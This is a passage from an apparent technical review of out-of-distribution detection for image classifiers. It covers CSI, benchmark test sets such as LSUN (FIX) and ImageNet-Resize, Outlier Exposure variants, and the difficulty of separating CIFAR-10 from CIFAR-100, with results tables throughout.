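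Tack and colleagues also average the score over random crops and colour changes of the test image. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 40 raised AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1%, and using only crops of a typical size brought it to 94.3%. Averaging over this many samples makes testing slow. Replacing the training set with cluster centres numbering 1% of its size shortened the search for the nearest training image and lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points.

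### The version with class labels

When class labels are available, CSI combines them with the rotations. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), which uses CSI in a system that learns new classes over time, explains that each original class gains three rotation classes, so CIFAR-10 has 40 classes, such as "upright cat" and "cat turned by 90 degrees". Training pulls images with the same combined label together and pushes all others apart, as SupCLR does with ordinary labels. CSI then needs no separate loss for predicting the rotation, because the combined labels already include it.

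Tack and colleagues then train a linear classifier on the features and use its softmax confidence as the detection score. In a variant, they rotate the test image in four ways, average the class logits for the matching rotations, and apply softmax to the average. This takes four times as long as a single prediction.

### Results on CIFAR-10

All detectors in this table use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The values are AUROC in percent. The last column gives results on blends of CIFAR-10 test images.

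| Detector | SVHN | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet (FIX) | CIFAR-100 | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without class labels* | | | | | |
| Rotation prediction | 97.6 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 97.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 68.1 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| *With class labels* | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 88.6 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 75.4 |
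| SupCLR classifier | 97.3 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 75.7 |
| CSI | 96.5 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 78.5 |
| CSI, averaged over rotations | 97.9 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |

Among the methods without labels, CSI's lead is small on SVHN, where the others already scored near the maximum, and large on the harder sets. It ranked 10.8% of pairs of a CIFAR-10 and a CIFAR-100 image in the wrong order, compared with 17.7% for the next best method. Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, had done far worse. Tack and colleagues quote earlier results in which the model Glow ranked 58.2% of pairs correctly on CIFAR-100 and only 8.3% on SVHN, because it nearly always assigned the digits a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 images.

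CSI without labels also outperformed the ordinary labelled classifier on every set. This comparison is uneven because CSI averages over many versions of each test image, while the classifier makes a single prediction per image.

Adding labels to CSI improved its result on CIFAR-100 but lowered its result on SVHN from 99.8% to 96.5%, or 97.9% with averaging over rotations. The labelled version also uses a different detection score, softmax confidence instead of similarity and norm, so the drop doesn't prove that labels made the features worse. Labelled CSI classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 93.0% for the cross-entropy classifier, and averaging over rotations raised labelled CSI's accuracy to 96.1%.

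### Are blended images OOD?

The blends are the hardest set in the table for every detector. Tack and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on generative models. They made each of the 10,000 images by linearly interpolating CIFAR-10 test images, so every pixel is a weighted average of the corresponding pixels in the originals. They don't state the weights.

Whether a half-and-half blend of a cat and a truck is OOD for CIFAR-10 depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues formally define images as OOD if they fall where the ID distribution has practically no probability. The blend meets this definition because CIFAR-10 contains only ordinary photographs. The usual definition counts an image as OOD only if its class is unknown, which excludes the blend because cat and truck are both CIFAR-10 classes.

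The weights also matter, because most people would call a blend of 95% cat and 5% truck a cat, and a detector that must tolerate changes of style should accept it. If the pairs were random, about one blend in ten would combine two images of the same class, and a single known label might still be right for it.

Averaging two unrelated images in equal parts also roughly halves the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the blends smoother. The smoothness rule separated the blends from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 66.2%, better than rotation prediction.

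CSI scored 79.3%, well above the smoothness rule, so it probably responds to more than smoothness. But the blends measure sensitivity to unnatural images, and a low score on them is weak evidence that a detector would miss an unknown class, so an average over hard OOD sets should leave them out.

### Similar classes

CSI's averages on one-class CIFAR-10 are high, but seven of the 90 combinations of one known and one unknown class had an AUROC below 80%. The table lists these seven, along with the result when the two classes swap roles.

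| Known class | Unknown class | AUROC | AUROC with roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 67.0 | 90.3 |
| Deer | Horse | 69.0 | 94.2 |
| Truck | Car | 72.3 | 95.0 |
| Airplane | Car | 74.1 | 99.3 |
| Dog | Horse | 76.6 | 97.4 |
| Cat | Horse | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| Airplane | Ship | 79.6 | 96.6 |

Tack and colleagues comment that the confusions match human intuition, and most of the confused pairs do look alike. But resemblance alone doesn't explain why the results depend on which class the network was trained on. A network trained on cats often accepts dogs, while one trained on dogs rejects most cats.

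Horses or cars are the unknown class in five of the seven pairs. They gave the two best averages when used as the known class, 98.6% for horses and 99.1% for cars. Both usually stand upright, which makes their rotation easy to predict. A network trained on deer may therefore predict the rotation of an upright horse with high confidence and give the horse a high score. Tack and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

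Each of these networks was trained on only one class. A network trained on all ten classes has to learn to distinguish cats from dogs, so the 67.0% doesn't predict how CSI would handle an unknown animal in the ordinary CIFAR-10 test.

### Scenes and textures

Scenes were difficult for every method that didn't use labels. With ImageNet-30 as the ID set and Places-365 photographs as OOD, rotation prediction scored 52.6%, the version that also predicts shifts scored 53.1%, and CSI scored 78.3%, its lowest result on the eight OOD sets in this experiment. Landscapes and rooms have an obvious top and bottom, so a network may be able to predict their rotation without having seen such scenes before.

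Labels helped a great deal on Places-365. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled ImageNet-30 images scored 90.5%, far above CSI without labels, and CSI with labels scored 92.5%. On photographs of food, CSI without labels did better than the ordinary classifier, scoring 89.2% against 79.8%.

Rotation does not work as CSI's transformation when images look the same from every side. Tack and colleagues trained on a collection of textures and used pictures of textiles as OOD. Plain SimCLR could hardly tell the textures from their rotated copies, giving rotation an OOD-ness of 50.6%. CSI's loss trains the network to separate these copies even though they have no visible difference, and its AUROC was 65.9%, compared with 70.3% for plain SimCLR. With added noise instead of rotation, CSI reached 80.1%. Pictures of steel surfaces and aerial photographs pose the same problem. The poster for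 *CSI* lists the choice of transformation as an open question.

### Training cost

CSI trains on unlabelled images for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. If each pass uses two copies of every CIFAR-10 photograph in each of four orientations, the network processes 400 million images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues trains for 100 epochs and processes 5 million.

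Sun and colleagues left CSI out of their ImageNet comparison because they estimated training would take three months on eight Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics cards, which they called "computationally prohibitive". Zhang and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train it, even on a version of ImageNet with only 200 classes, so their table has no ImageNet result for CSI.

### Comparisons since 2020

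Tack and colleagues' results were the best available in 2020, but CSI does not rank near the top in later comparisons. In 2022 Sun and colleagues compared it with two detectors trained with SupCLR, without rotated negatives. Averaged over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10, CSI had an FPR95 of 24.2%. A SupCLR network had 16.5% with the Mahalanobis score and 11.1% with the nearest-neighbour score. So a better score on simpler features reduced errors more than CSI's rotations did. CSI came first only on iSUN, where noise from resizing may have helped it, because Liang and colleagues had shrunk those images for ODIN.

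Zhang and colleagues ran CSI on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets. It averaged 89.5%, slightly above softmax confidence at 88.0% but below the nearest-neighbour score at 90.6%. Rotation prediction combined with class labels, an idea CSI was meant to improve on, reached 92.7%, the best result without auxiliary outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, CSI averaged 66.3% on far-OOD sets, compared with 77.8% for softmax confidence. It also classified only 61.6% of the ID images correctly, compared with 77.3% for an ordinary classifier.

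The rerun may underestimate CSI. CSI's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2% in the rerun, well below the 94.8% that Tack and colleagues reported, which suggests that the training was shorter or less successful. Reruns of rotation prediction also vary. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that rotation prediction scored 86.6% on near-OOD images with a classification accuracy of only 80.2%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a classification accuracy of 95.4%.

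Recent comparisons add little evidence about CSI. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, include it in a comparison of 34 methods, but only in the appendix. They probably copied its near-OOD and far-OOD averages from Zhang and colleagues, whose figures are identical. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) evaluates four ways of training a classifier, but not CSI's rotation-based contrastive learning.

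Detectors that don't use labels now often start from a large pretrained network. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, left such networks unchanged and fitted only a small detector to their features, using unlabelled ID images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, DINOv2 with a Mahalanobis score reached 95.2%, six points more than CSI. With SVHN as the OOD set, the same combination scored 82.9%, far below CSI's 99.8%.

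The comparison with CSI is unequal because DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of other images, while CSI was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. CSI may still be worth trying when the dataset is small and no suitable pretrained network exists. But in published results, rotation-based contrastive training is no longer competitive on the standard benchmarks, and none of these comparisons shows that it works at the scale of ImageNet-1k.

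## How later papers used the CSI test sets, and which ImageNet-R they meant

Researchers kept using CSI's test sets after better detectors replaced CSI itself. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) used both LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), noting that the older files contain resizing artifacts. Cohen and colleagues used only the LSUN set because they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

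Later papers copied the version of the test by Sun and colleagues, who ran two detectors on four "hard" OOD sets in 2022. Both detectors used a network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR95 in percent, where lower is better.

| Detector | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet (FIX) | "ImageNet-R" | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 21.52 | 25.92 | 29.92 | 38.83 |
| SSD+ | 29.86 | 32.26 | 45.62 | 45.50 |

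The CSI test sets are much harder than the usual ones. KNN+ wrongly accepted 21.52% of the images in LSUN (FIX), which are whole scenes shrunk to CIFAR size, but only 1.78% of LSUN photographs cropped to that size.

### KNN+ and SSD+

KNN+ and SSD+ use the same network, trained with SupCLR (also called SupCon), and differ only in their scores. KNN+ uses the nearest-neighbour score, and SSD+ uses a Mahalanobis score with a mean and a covariance matrix for each class.

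*SSD* (2021) explains why the covariance matters for a near-OOD pair such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The directions in which the features vary most are the least useful for separating the two datasets, but Euclidean distance gives them the most weight. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose an image deviates by 10 in a direction with variance 100, and by 3 in a direction with variance 1. Its squared Euclidean distance is 100 + 9, mostly from the first direction, while its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 + 9, mostly from the second.

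A mean and a covariance matrix still describe a class badly if its features don't form a single Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues tested the features statistically and rejected the Gaussian assumption. If a network put airplanes in flight and airplanes on the ground into two separate groups, for example, the class mean would fall in the empty space between them. An unknown object whose features landed there would get an excellent Mahalanobis score but a poor KNN+ score, because no training image was nearby.

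### Resized images or renditions?

Outside this group of papers, "ImageNet-R" usually means ImageNet-Renditions, which contains images such as drawings and sculptures. In Sun and colleagues' table, it almost certainly means ImageNet-Resize, the old set with the artifacts.

Sun and colleagues write that they follow CSI in choosing their hard test sets. Tack and colleagues tested CSI on ImageNet-Resize but not on any renditions. Sun and colleagues' code page links to files named LSUN_fix, ImageNet_fix and ImageNet_resize, but not to any file of renditions.

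The letter R also fits an older habit of marking resized test sets with an "r". *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) abbreviates a resized Tiny ImageNet set to "TINr" and a cropped LSUN set to "LSUNc". The Detectors software library labels the two LSUN sets from the ODIN paper "LSUN (r)" and "LSUN (c)". The library's download link for the cropped set is the same as the LSUN link on Sun and colleagues' code page, so they took at least some of their files from the ODIN release.

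Three later papers that repeated the test spell the name out as "ImageNet-Resize":

- Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, where they propose a method called DOE.
- Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they propose DAL.
- Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

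Wang, Fang and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 30.52% for KNN+ on ImageNet-Resize, close to the 29.92% that Sun and colleagues report on "ImageNet-R". None of the three papers treats the data as a set of renditions.

Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-Renditions would test something different, because a drawing of a dog is a covariate shift for a CIFAR-10 classifier rather than an unknown class.

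Tack and colleagues had replaced ImageNet-Resize with ImageNet (FIX) because noise made the original too easy. All three papers kept ImageNet-Resize and dropped ImageNet (FIX), so the set judged too easy became a standard "hard" set. Wu and colleagues even credit ImageNet-Resize to CSI.

### Why the noisy set was harder than its replacement

All seven detectors in the comparison by Tack and colleagues had a higher AUROC on ImageNet-Resize than on ImageNet (FIX). But KNN+ and SSD+ did worse on ImageNet-Resize than on ImageNet (FIX).

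An artifact helps a detector only if the detector's features preserve it. SupCLR trains the network to give similar features to all images of a class, even after random crops and colour changes. Speckle has little to do with an image's class, so the network may discard most of it. In Tack and colleagues' results, a SupCLR classifier scored only 0.9 points higher on the noisy set. The Gram matrices detector, which is sensitive to texture, by contrast depended heavily on aliasing.

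If the noise hardly affects KNN+ and SSD+, which set is harder depends on what the photographs show. One difference is that ImageNet-Resize still includes images of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats, which Tack and colleagues kept out of ImageNet (FIX).

As a rough calculation, suppose both detectors accept 95% of the overlapping images, as they do with real CIFAR-10 images, and accept the rest as often as they accept ImageNet (FIX) images. An overlap of 6% would then explain the higher error of KNN+, but explaining the higher error of SSD+ would take an overlap of 21%. Both detectors were tested on the same images, so overlap alone can't explain both results. The other photographs in ImageNet-Resize must be harder too, at least for a Mahalanobis score. Sun and colleagues don't discuss the reversal.

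### CIDER

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, changed the training and kept the nearest-neighbour score. They found that in a SupCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, the features of ID and OOD images were on average only about 30 degrees apart. Their method, CIDER, scales every feature vector to length one, keeps a running average of each class's feature vectors as that class's prototype, and combines two losses.

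The compactness loss pulls an image with feature vector z towards the prototype μ of its own class c:

L_comp = −log [ exp(z·μ_c/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z·μⱼ/τ) ]

This has the same form as the contrastive loss in CSI, but with class prototypes instead of individual images. The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. For each class i, it averages exp(μᵢ·μⱼ/τ) over the other classes j and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over all classes. With two classes and the temperature τ = 0.1 that Ming and colleagues use, this loss is 5 when the prototypes are 60 degrees apart and 0 when they are at right angles.

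Ming and colleagues use the example of a fox, an unknown class that resembles both cat and dog, to illustrate the purpose of moving classes apart. The fox's features tend to fall between those two classes, so moving the classes apart leaves more empty space around the fox's features.

Wu and colleagues ran CIDER on the hard sets. The table compares their results with those Wang, Fang and colleagues got for three detectors that don't use auxiliary outliers. CIFAR-10 is the ID set, and the values are FPR95 in percent.

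| Detector | Source | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet-Resize | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Wang, Fang and colleagues | 6.42 | 46.46 | 50.47 |
| KNN+ | Wang, Fang and colleagues | 24.88 | 30.52 | 40.00 |
| CSI | Wang, Fang and colleagues | 39.79 | 37.47 | 45.64 |
| CIDER | Wu and colleagues | 8.98 | 43.45 | 55.84 |

CIDER accepted few of the LSUN scenes but more than half of the CIFAR-100 images. Dispersion may help with scenes that resemble no known class, but much less with CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, whose features probably lie next to those of CIFAR-10's trucks. On CIFAR-100, CIDER had a slightly better AUROC than KNN+ (90.0% versus 89.1%), but its FPR95 was almost 16 points worse.

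CSI is the only one of the four that did better on ImageNet-Resize than on LSUN (FIX). It is trained to tell individual images apart, which favors keeping fine detail such as speckle more than SupCLR's training does.

The low LSUN (FIX) figures for energy and CIDER should be treated with caution. Anirudh and Thiagarajan measured an FPR95 of 32% to 35% for the energy score on properly shrunk LSUN photographs, about five times the 6.42% here. The networks differ, but the 6.42% also looks odd beside the results for other scene sets in the same paper. In their main test, Wang, Fang and colleagues found that the energy score accepted 4.42% of an LSUN set and 33.84% of the shrunken iSUN scenes. Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern for CIDER, with 7.45% on LSUN and 26.03% on iSUN. Both detectors' results on "LSUN (FIX)" are therefore close to their results on the ordinary LSUN set, which in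 many papers consists of crops. A mix-up of files would explain this, although the KNN+ and CSI rows show no sign of one.

### Training with auxiliary outliers

Much larger improvements came from showing the network extra images during training. Outlier Exposure, the standard method, comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They took a trained classifier and continued its training for ten epochs on a mixture of ID images and auxiliary outliers. For an ID image x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss with K classes is

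L = −log f_y(x) + λ · [ −(1/K) Σⱼ log fⱼ(x′) ]

where fⱼ is the probability the classifier gives to class j. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on the outlier. With ten classes, the bracket is 2.30 when each class gets 10%, and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 for images. After training, softmax confidence serves as the detection score.

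The outliers can look different from the OOD images in the test, but they have to be varied. A house-number digit classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers learned to reject letters from street signs and emojis. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

Because this training lowers a classifier's confidence on a wide range of images, it may also lower its confidence on unusual pictures of its own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with Outlier Exposure and one without. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

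Later methods try to make the outliers more useful. Wang, Fang and colleagues address the mismatch between auxiliary outliers and the OOD images a detector is later used on. Their method, DAL, moves each outlier's feature vector in ten small steps towards a position where the network performs worst, with a penalty for moving far. The network then trains on the shifted vectors. DOE has the same aim but perturbs the network's weights.

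Wu and colleagues use neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training. The feature vectors of each class gather around the direction of that class's final-layer weights. With ten classes, the ID features therefore occupy only about ten dimensions of a much larger space. Wu and colleagues add a loss that pushes outliers into the unused dimensions, at right angles to all ten class directions.

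The table gives the FPR95 of these methods in percent, again with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

| Detector | Auxiliary outliers | Source | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet-Resize | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | Tiny ImageNet | Wang, Ye and colleagues | 10.45 | 14.95 | 53.55 |
| DOE | Tiny ImageNet | Wang, Ye and colleagues | 3.00 | 7.20 | 41.55 |
| Outlier Exposure | 80 Million Tiny Images | Wang, Fang and colleagues | 1.75 | 6.76 | 29.40 |
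| DOE | 80 Million Tiny Images | Wang, Fang and colleagues | 1.97 | 5.98 | 29.75 |
| DAL | 80 Million Tiny Images | Wang, Fang and colleagues | 1.39 | 5.60 | 25.45 |
| Outlier Exposure | 80 Million Tiny Images | Wu and colleagues | 1.00 | 7.20 | 25.05 |
| DAL | 80 Million Tiny Images | Wu and colleagues | 0.65 | 3.75 | 26.00 |
| Neural-collapse method | 80 Million Tiny Images | Wu and colleagues | 0.75 | 4.65 | 24.60 |

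With outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, all the methods reduce the error on LSUN (FIX) to between 0.65% and 2%, but they still accept roughly 25% to 30% of CIFAR-100 images.

The source of the outliers seems to matter more than the method. Outlier Exposure's error on CIFAR-100 was 53.55% with Tiny ImageNet and 29.40% with 80 Million Tiny Images, though the training schedules may also differ, so the outliers may not account for the whole gap. Among methods using 80 Million Tiny Images, errors on CIFAR-100 differ by at most about five points. DOE's 12-point lead over Outlier Exposure disappeared with the larger collection. DAL's four-point lead disappeared when Wu and colleagues reran both methods with their own settings. They also found that DAL's results varied considerably between identical runs.

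### Overlap between the outliers and the test

80 Million Tiny Images is also the source of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which probably explains why it works so well on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that appears in either CIFAR dataset, so a detector can't train on the exact test images, but other photographs of the same kinds of object can remain. A detector may therefore have trained on many pickup trucks labelled as outliers before it is tested on the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

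Wang, Fang and colleagues also removed images whose labels match the known classes. Otherwise, a picture of a cat among the outliers would train a CIFAR-10 classifier to give cats low confidence. This step does not remove images of CIFAR-100's classes, so the detectors that scored near 25% may have been trained on examples of the "unknown" classes. Their scores would probably be worse on classes that were really new.

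Wang, Ye and colleagues faced a different overlap because they used Tiny ImageNet as their outliers. They say they removed Tiny ImageNet's classes from ImageNet-Resize, which they describe as having 1,000 classes. But the ImageNet-Resize released with ODIN comes from Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, so removing them would leave no images. Wang, Ye and colleagues may have resized the full ImageNet themselves, or the description may be wrong. Wang, Fang and colleagues repeat the description almost word for word, although their outliers come from another collection. ImageNet-Resize scores from different papers may therefore be based on different images.

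### The test sets in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use ODIN-style resized images. *TSRE* (2025) tests a CIFAR-100 classifier on resized LSUN and iSUN, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also includes both resized sets. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) uses the same two sets among its five OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Its method, RecOE, fits one low-dimensional subspace to the features of ID images and another to those of auxiliary outliers, and scores an image by which subspace reconstructs it better. RecOE reduced the average FPR95 to 4.36%, from 13.76% with Outlier Exposure.

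The old files may be riskier here because Shen and colleagues trained with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, which also consists of shrunken photographs. Its images may contain noise like that in the old resized LSUN set, which Kim and colleagues rebuilt with a correct resize operation. If so, a subspace fitted to these outliers could capture the noise, and RecOE could then use it to detect the test images. RecOE also did well on near-OOD sets for ImageNet, where this problem doesn't arise, so noise is unlikely to explain all of its advantage. Running it on LSUN (FIX) with cleanly resized outliers would show how much the noise contributes on CIFAR-10.

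LSUN (FIX) is still useful for detectors trained without auxiliary outliers, if researchers check they have the right file. For detectors trained with outliers, it leaves almost no room for improvement. In the table above, all the scores from Wu and colleagues are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each test used 2,000 images. In that case, DAL's 0.65% and the neural-collapse method's 0.75% differ by two images. ImageNet-Resize leaves slightly more room, but its noise, its overlap with CIFAR-10 and its uncertain contents make a better score hard to interpret, so ImageNet (FIX) would be the better choice.

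Some researchers now use "hard" for other tests. The hard benchmarks in *LoD* (2025) include splits of a single dataset, such as six random CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the other four as OOD, so that ID and OOD images don't differ in resizing or source. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that sets such as LSUN are mostly far-OOD for a CIFAR classifier, since a model trained on cats, cars and birds is unlikely to confuse them with bedrooms and towers. Its main experiments use near-OOD classes instead.

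## Telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the usual near-OOD pair for small images. Their images have the same size and come from the same source, so the pixel smoothness rule does little better than guessing, and a detector has to rely on what the images show.

No class appears in both datasets, but many classes in one closely resemble classes in the other. CIFAR-10 has trucks and automobiles, while CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, buses and streetcars. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and looked for the CIFAR-100 images it was most likely to accept as CIFAR-10 images. Of the twelve worst mistakes they show, seven are pickup trucks, two are buses and one is a streetcar.

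### Why CIFAR-100 is harder as the ID set

Either dataset can serve as the ID set, with the other as OOD. The table lists AUROC results, in percent, that Winkens and colleagues collected for both directions.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| ODIN | 85.8 | 77.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.2 | 77.5 |
| Gram matrices | 79.0 | 67.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.3 | 75.7 |
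| Contrastive training (their method) | 92.9 | 78.3 |

Every detector is 8 to 18 points worse with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution (ID) set than with CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure has the best result with one ID set and nearly the worst with the other. CSI, which uses no class labels, scored 89.2% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

The Mahalanobis detector's 77.5% is probably too high, because it depends on tuning with images labelled as OOD. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) lists only 55.3% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same task.

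One likely reason for the gap is that CIFAR-100 is harder to classify. It has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 networks of Zhang and colleagues correctly classified 95% of CIFAR-10 test images but only 77% of CIFAR-100 test images. A classifier that often has low confidence on images from its own classes gives many ID images low scores, which overlap with those of OOD images.

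The classes also affect how hard the task is. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, some unknown classes, such as oranges and oak trees, resemble none of the ten known classes. When CIFAR-100 is the ID set, every unknown image shows an animal or a vehicle, and the 100 known classes include many animals and many vehicles.

The contrastive method in the table first trains the network to tell individual images apart, as in SimCLR, and then trains it on the class labels with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Label smoothing keeps the feature vectors of each class in a tighter cluster, which suits a Mahalanobis score. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, an ordinary classifier with the Mahalanobis score reached 63.9%. Label smoothing alone raised that to 74.1%, contrastive training alone to 72.1%, and the two together to 78.3%.

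### Measuring how close two classes are

Winkens and colleagues also wanted to measure how close an unknown class is to the known ones. One existing measure, openness, compares the number of classes in training and testing but not what the classes look like. Another, used by Liang and colleagues, is the statistical distance between pixels. Winkens and colleagues object that this distance can identify only nearly identical images.

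Their own measure is the confusion log probability (CLP). It is based on how often a classifier confuses unknown images with known classes after training on both. They trained five ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise together, which makes 486 classes. For a test image x, they average the five networks' probabilities for each class k to get c_k(x). For a set D of test images from an unknown class,

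CLP(D) = log [ (1/|D|) Σₓ Σₖ c_k(x) ]

where x runs over the images in D and k over the ID classes only. The inner sum is the total probability that an image belongs to the ID dataset. A CLP near zero means that the networks often mistake the unknown class for a known one, and a very negative CLP means that they almost never do.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, leopards have a CLP of −1.93, which means the networks assign a leopard an average probability of 14.5% of belonging to one of CIFAR-10's classes, such as cat or dog. Oak trees have a CLP of −5.34, which corresponds to 0.5%.

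CLP predicted fairly well which CIFAR-100 classes would be hard to detect. Detectors trained on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse on classes with a higher CLP, and a detector without contrastive training did worse than guessing on leopards. Contrastive training helped most on classes close to CIFAR-10, adding 18 points of AUROC for images with a CLP between −5 and 0.

The spread of CLP values also helps explain the difference between the two directions:

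- With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the CIFAR-100 classes range from −7.4 to −0.8, or from a 0.06% to a 45% chance of confusion.
- With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the CIFAR-10 classes range only from −4.5 to −2.6, or from 1.1% to 7.4%.

The first direction mixes very easy and very hard classes, while the second has no easy ones.

Averaged over whole datasets, however, CLP predicts the wrong order of difficulty. The networks gave CIFAR-100 images an 8.9% chance of belonging to CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 images only a 1.5% chance of belonging to CIFAR-100. This implies that detection is harder with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, but every detector in the table performed better that way. A few classes, such as pickup trucks, probably account for most of the 8.9%.

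The measure also fails to rank SVHN and Places365 correctly for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The networks confused the Places365 scenes with CIFAR-100 less often than the SVHN digits (0.03% against 0.15%), but the contrastive detector did much worse on the scenes (82.0% against 95.6%). Winkens and colleagues caution that such tiny probabilities are only as reliable as the networks' calibration. A more basic limitation is that CLP comes from networks trained on the unknown classes, whereas a detector must use features learned from the known classes alone.

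Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how sharply an ordinary classifier's loss curves when its weights change. The largest curvature was 6.1 times as high on near-OOD images as on ID images when CIFAR-10 was the ID set, but only 2.2 times as high when CIFAR-100 was. This fits with the task being harder when CIFAR-100 is the ID set, although the near-OOD averages also include Tiny ImageNet.

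### How well a person does

Fort and colleagues tested how well humans can tell the two datasets apart. They wrote a program that showed 20 images at a time, each equally likely to come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The user clicked on every image that seemed to belong to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, knowing only the class names and without seeing any training images.

The published human results come from one of the paper's authors, who judged 3,780 images in three sessions in April 2021. The AUROCs in each session were 96.14%, 95.67% and 96.03%, with a weighted average of 95.90%. Fort and colleagues don't claim that this is the best a person could do. They also note that their version of the task is easier for people than the reverse, which would require remembering 100 classes instead of 10.

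Comparing this figure with a detector's AUROC understates human ability. A click is a yes-or-no answer, and the AUROC of such answers is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted and the share of CIFAR-100 images rejected. The person was therefore right about 96% of the time, averaged over the two datasets. A detector with an AUROC of 96% usually makes more mistakes than that at any single threshold, because AUROC also reflects how well it ranks images.

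### A vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k

In 2021, the best published AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the ID set was about 85%. Fort and colleagues raised it to 96% with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. They took a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned all its weights on the ID dataset. They then applied the standard scores.

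They did the same with other networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. BiT is a ResNet. Like the transformer, MLP-Mixer divides the image into patches, but it combines them with simpler layers. The hybrid passes the image through a ResNet and then a transformer. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Pre-trained network | CIFAR-10 as ID, softmax | CIFAR-10 as ID, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 as ID, softmax | CIFAR-100 as ID, Mahalanobis |
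|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 85.9 | 95.5 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| BiT, larger | 85.3 | 94.6 | 83.7 | 90.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 96.3 | 97.9 | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| Vision transformer | 97.7 | 98.4 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| Hybrid | 97.8 | 98.5 | 92.1 | 96.2 |

Both the pre-training and the type of network mattered. The larger BiT classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the plain vision transformer (91.6% against 91.0%), but its Mahalanobis score was five points worse. Attention, the transformer's way of combining patches, can't fully explain the gap, because MLP-Mixer did almost as well without it.

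The hybrid is about as accurate as the human tester, despite its higher AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, a threshold that catches 95% of the CIFAR-100 images wrongly rejects 6.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, the hybrid is right about 94% of the time on average, compared with 96% for the human tester. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the hybrid wrongly rejects 18.7% of ID images at the equivalent threshold.

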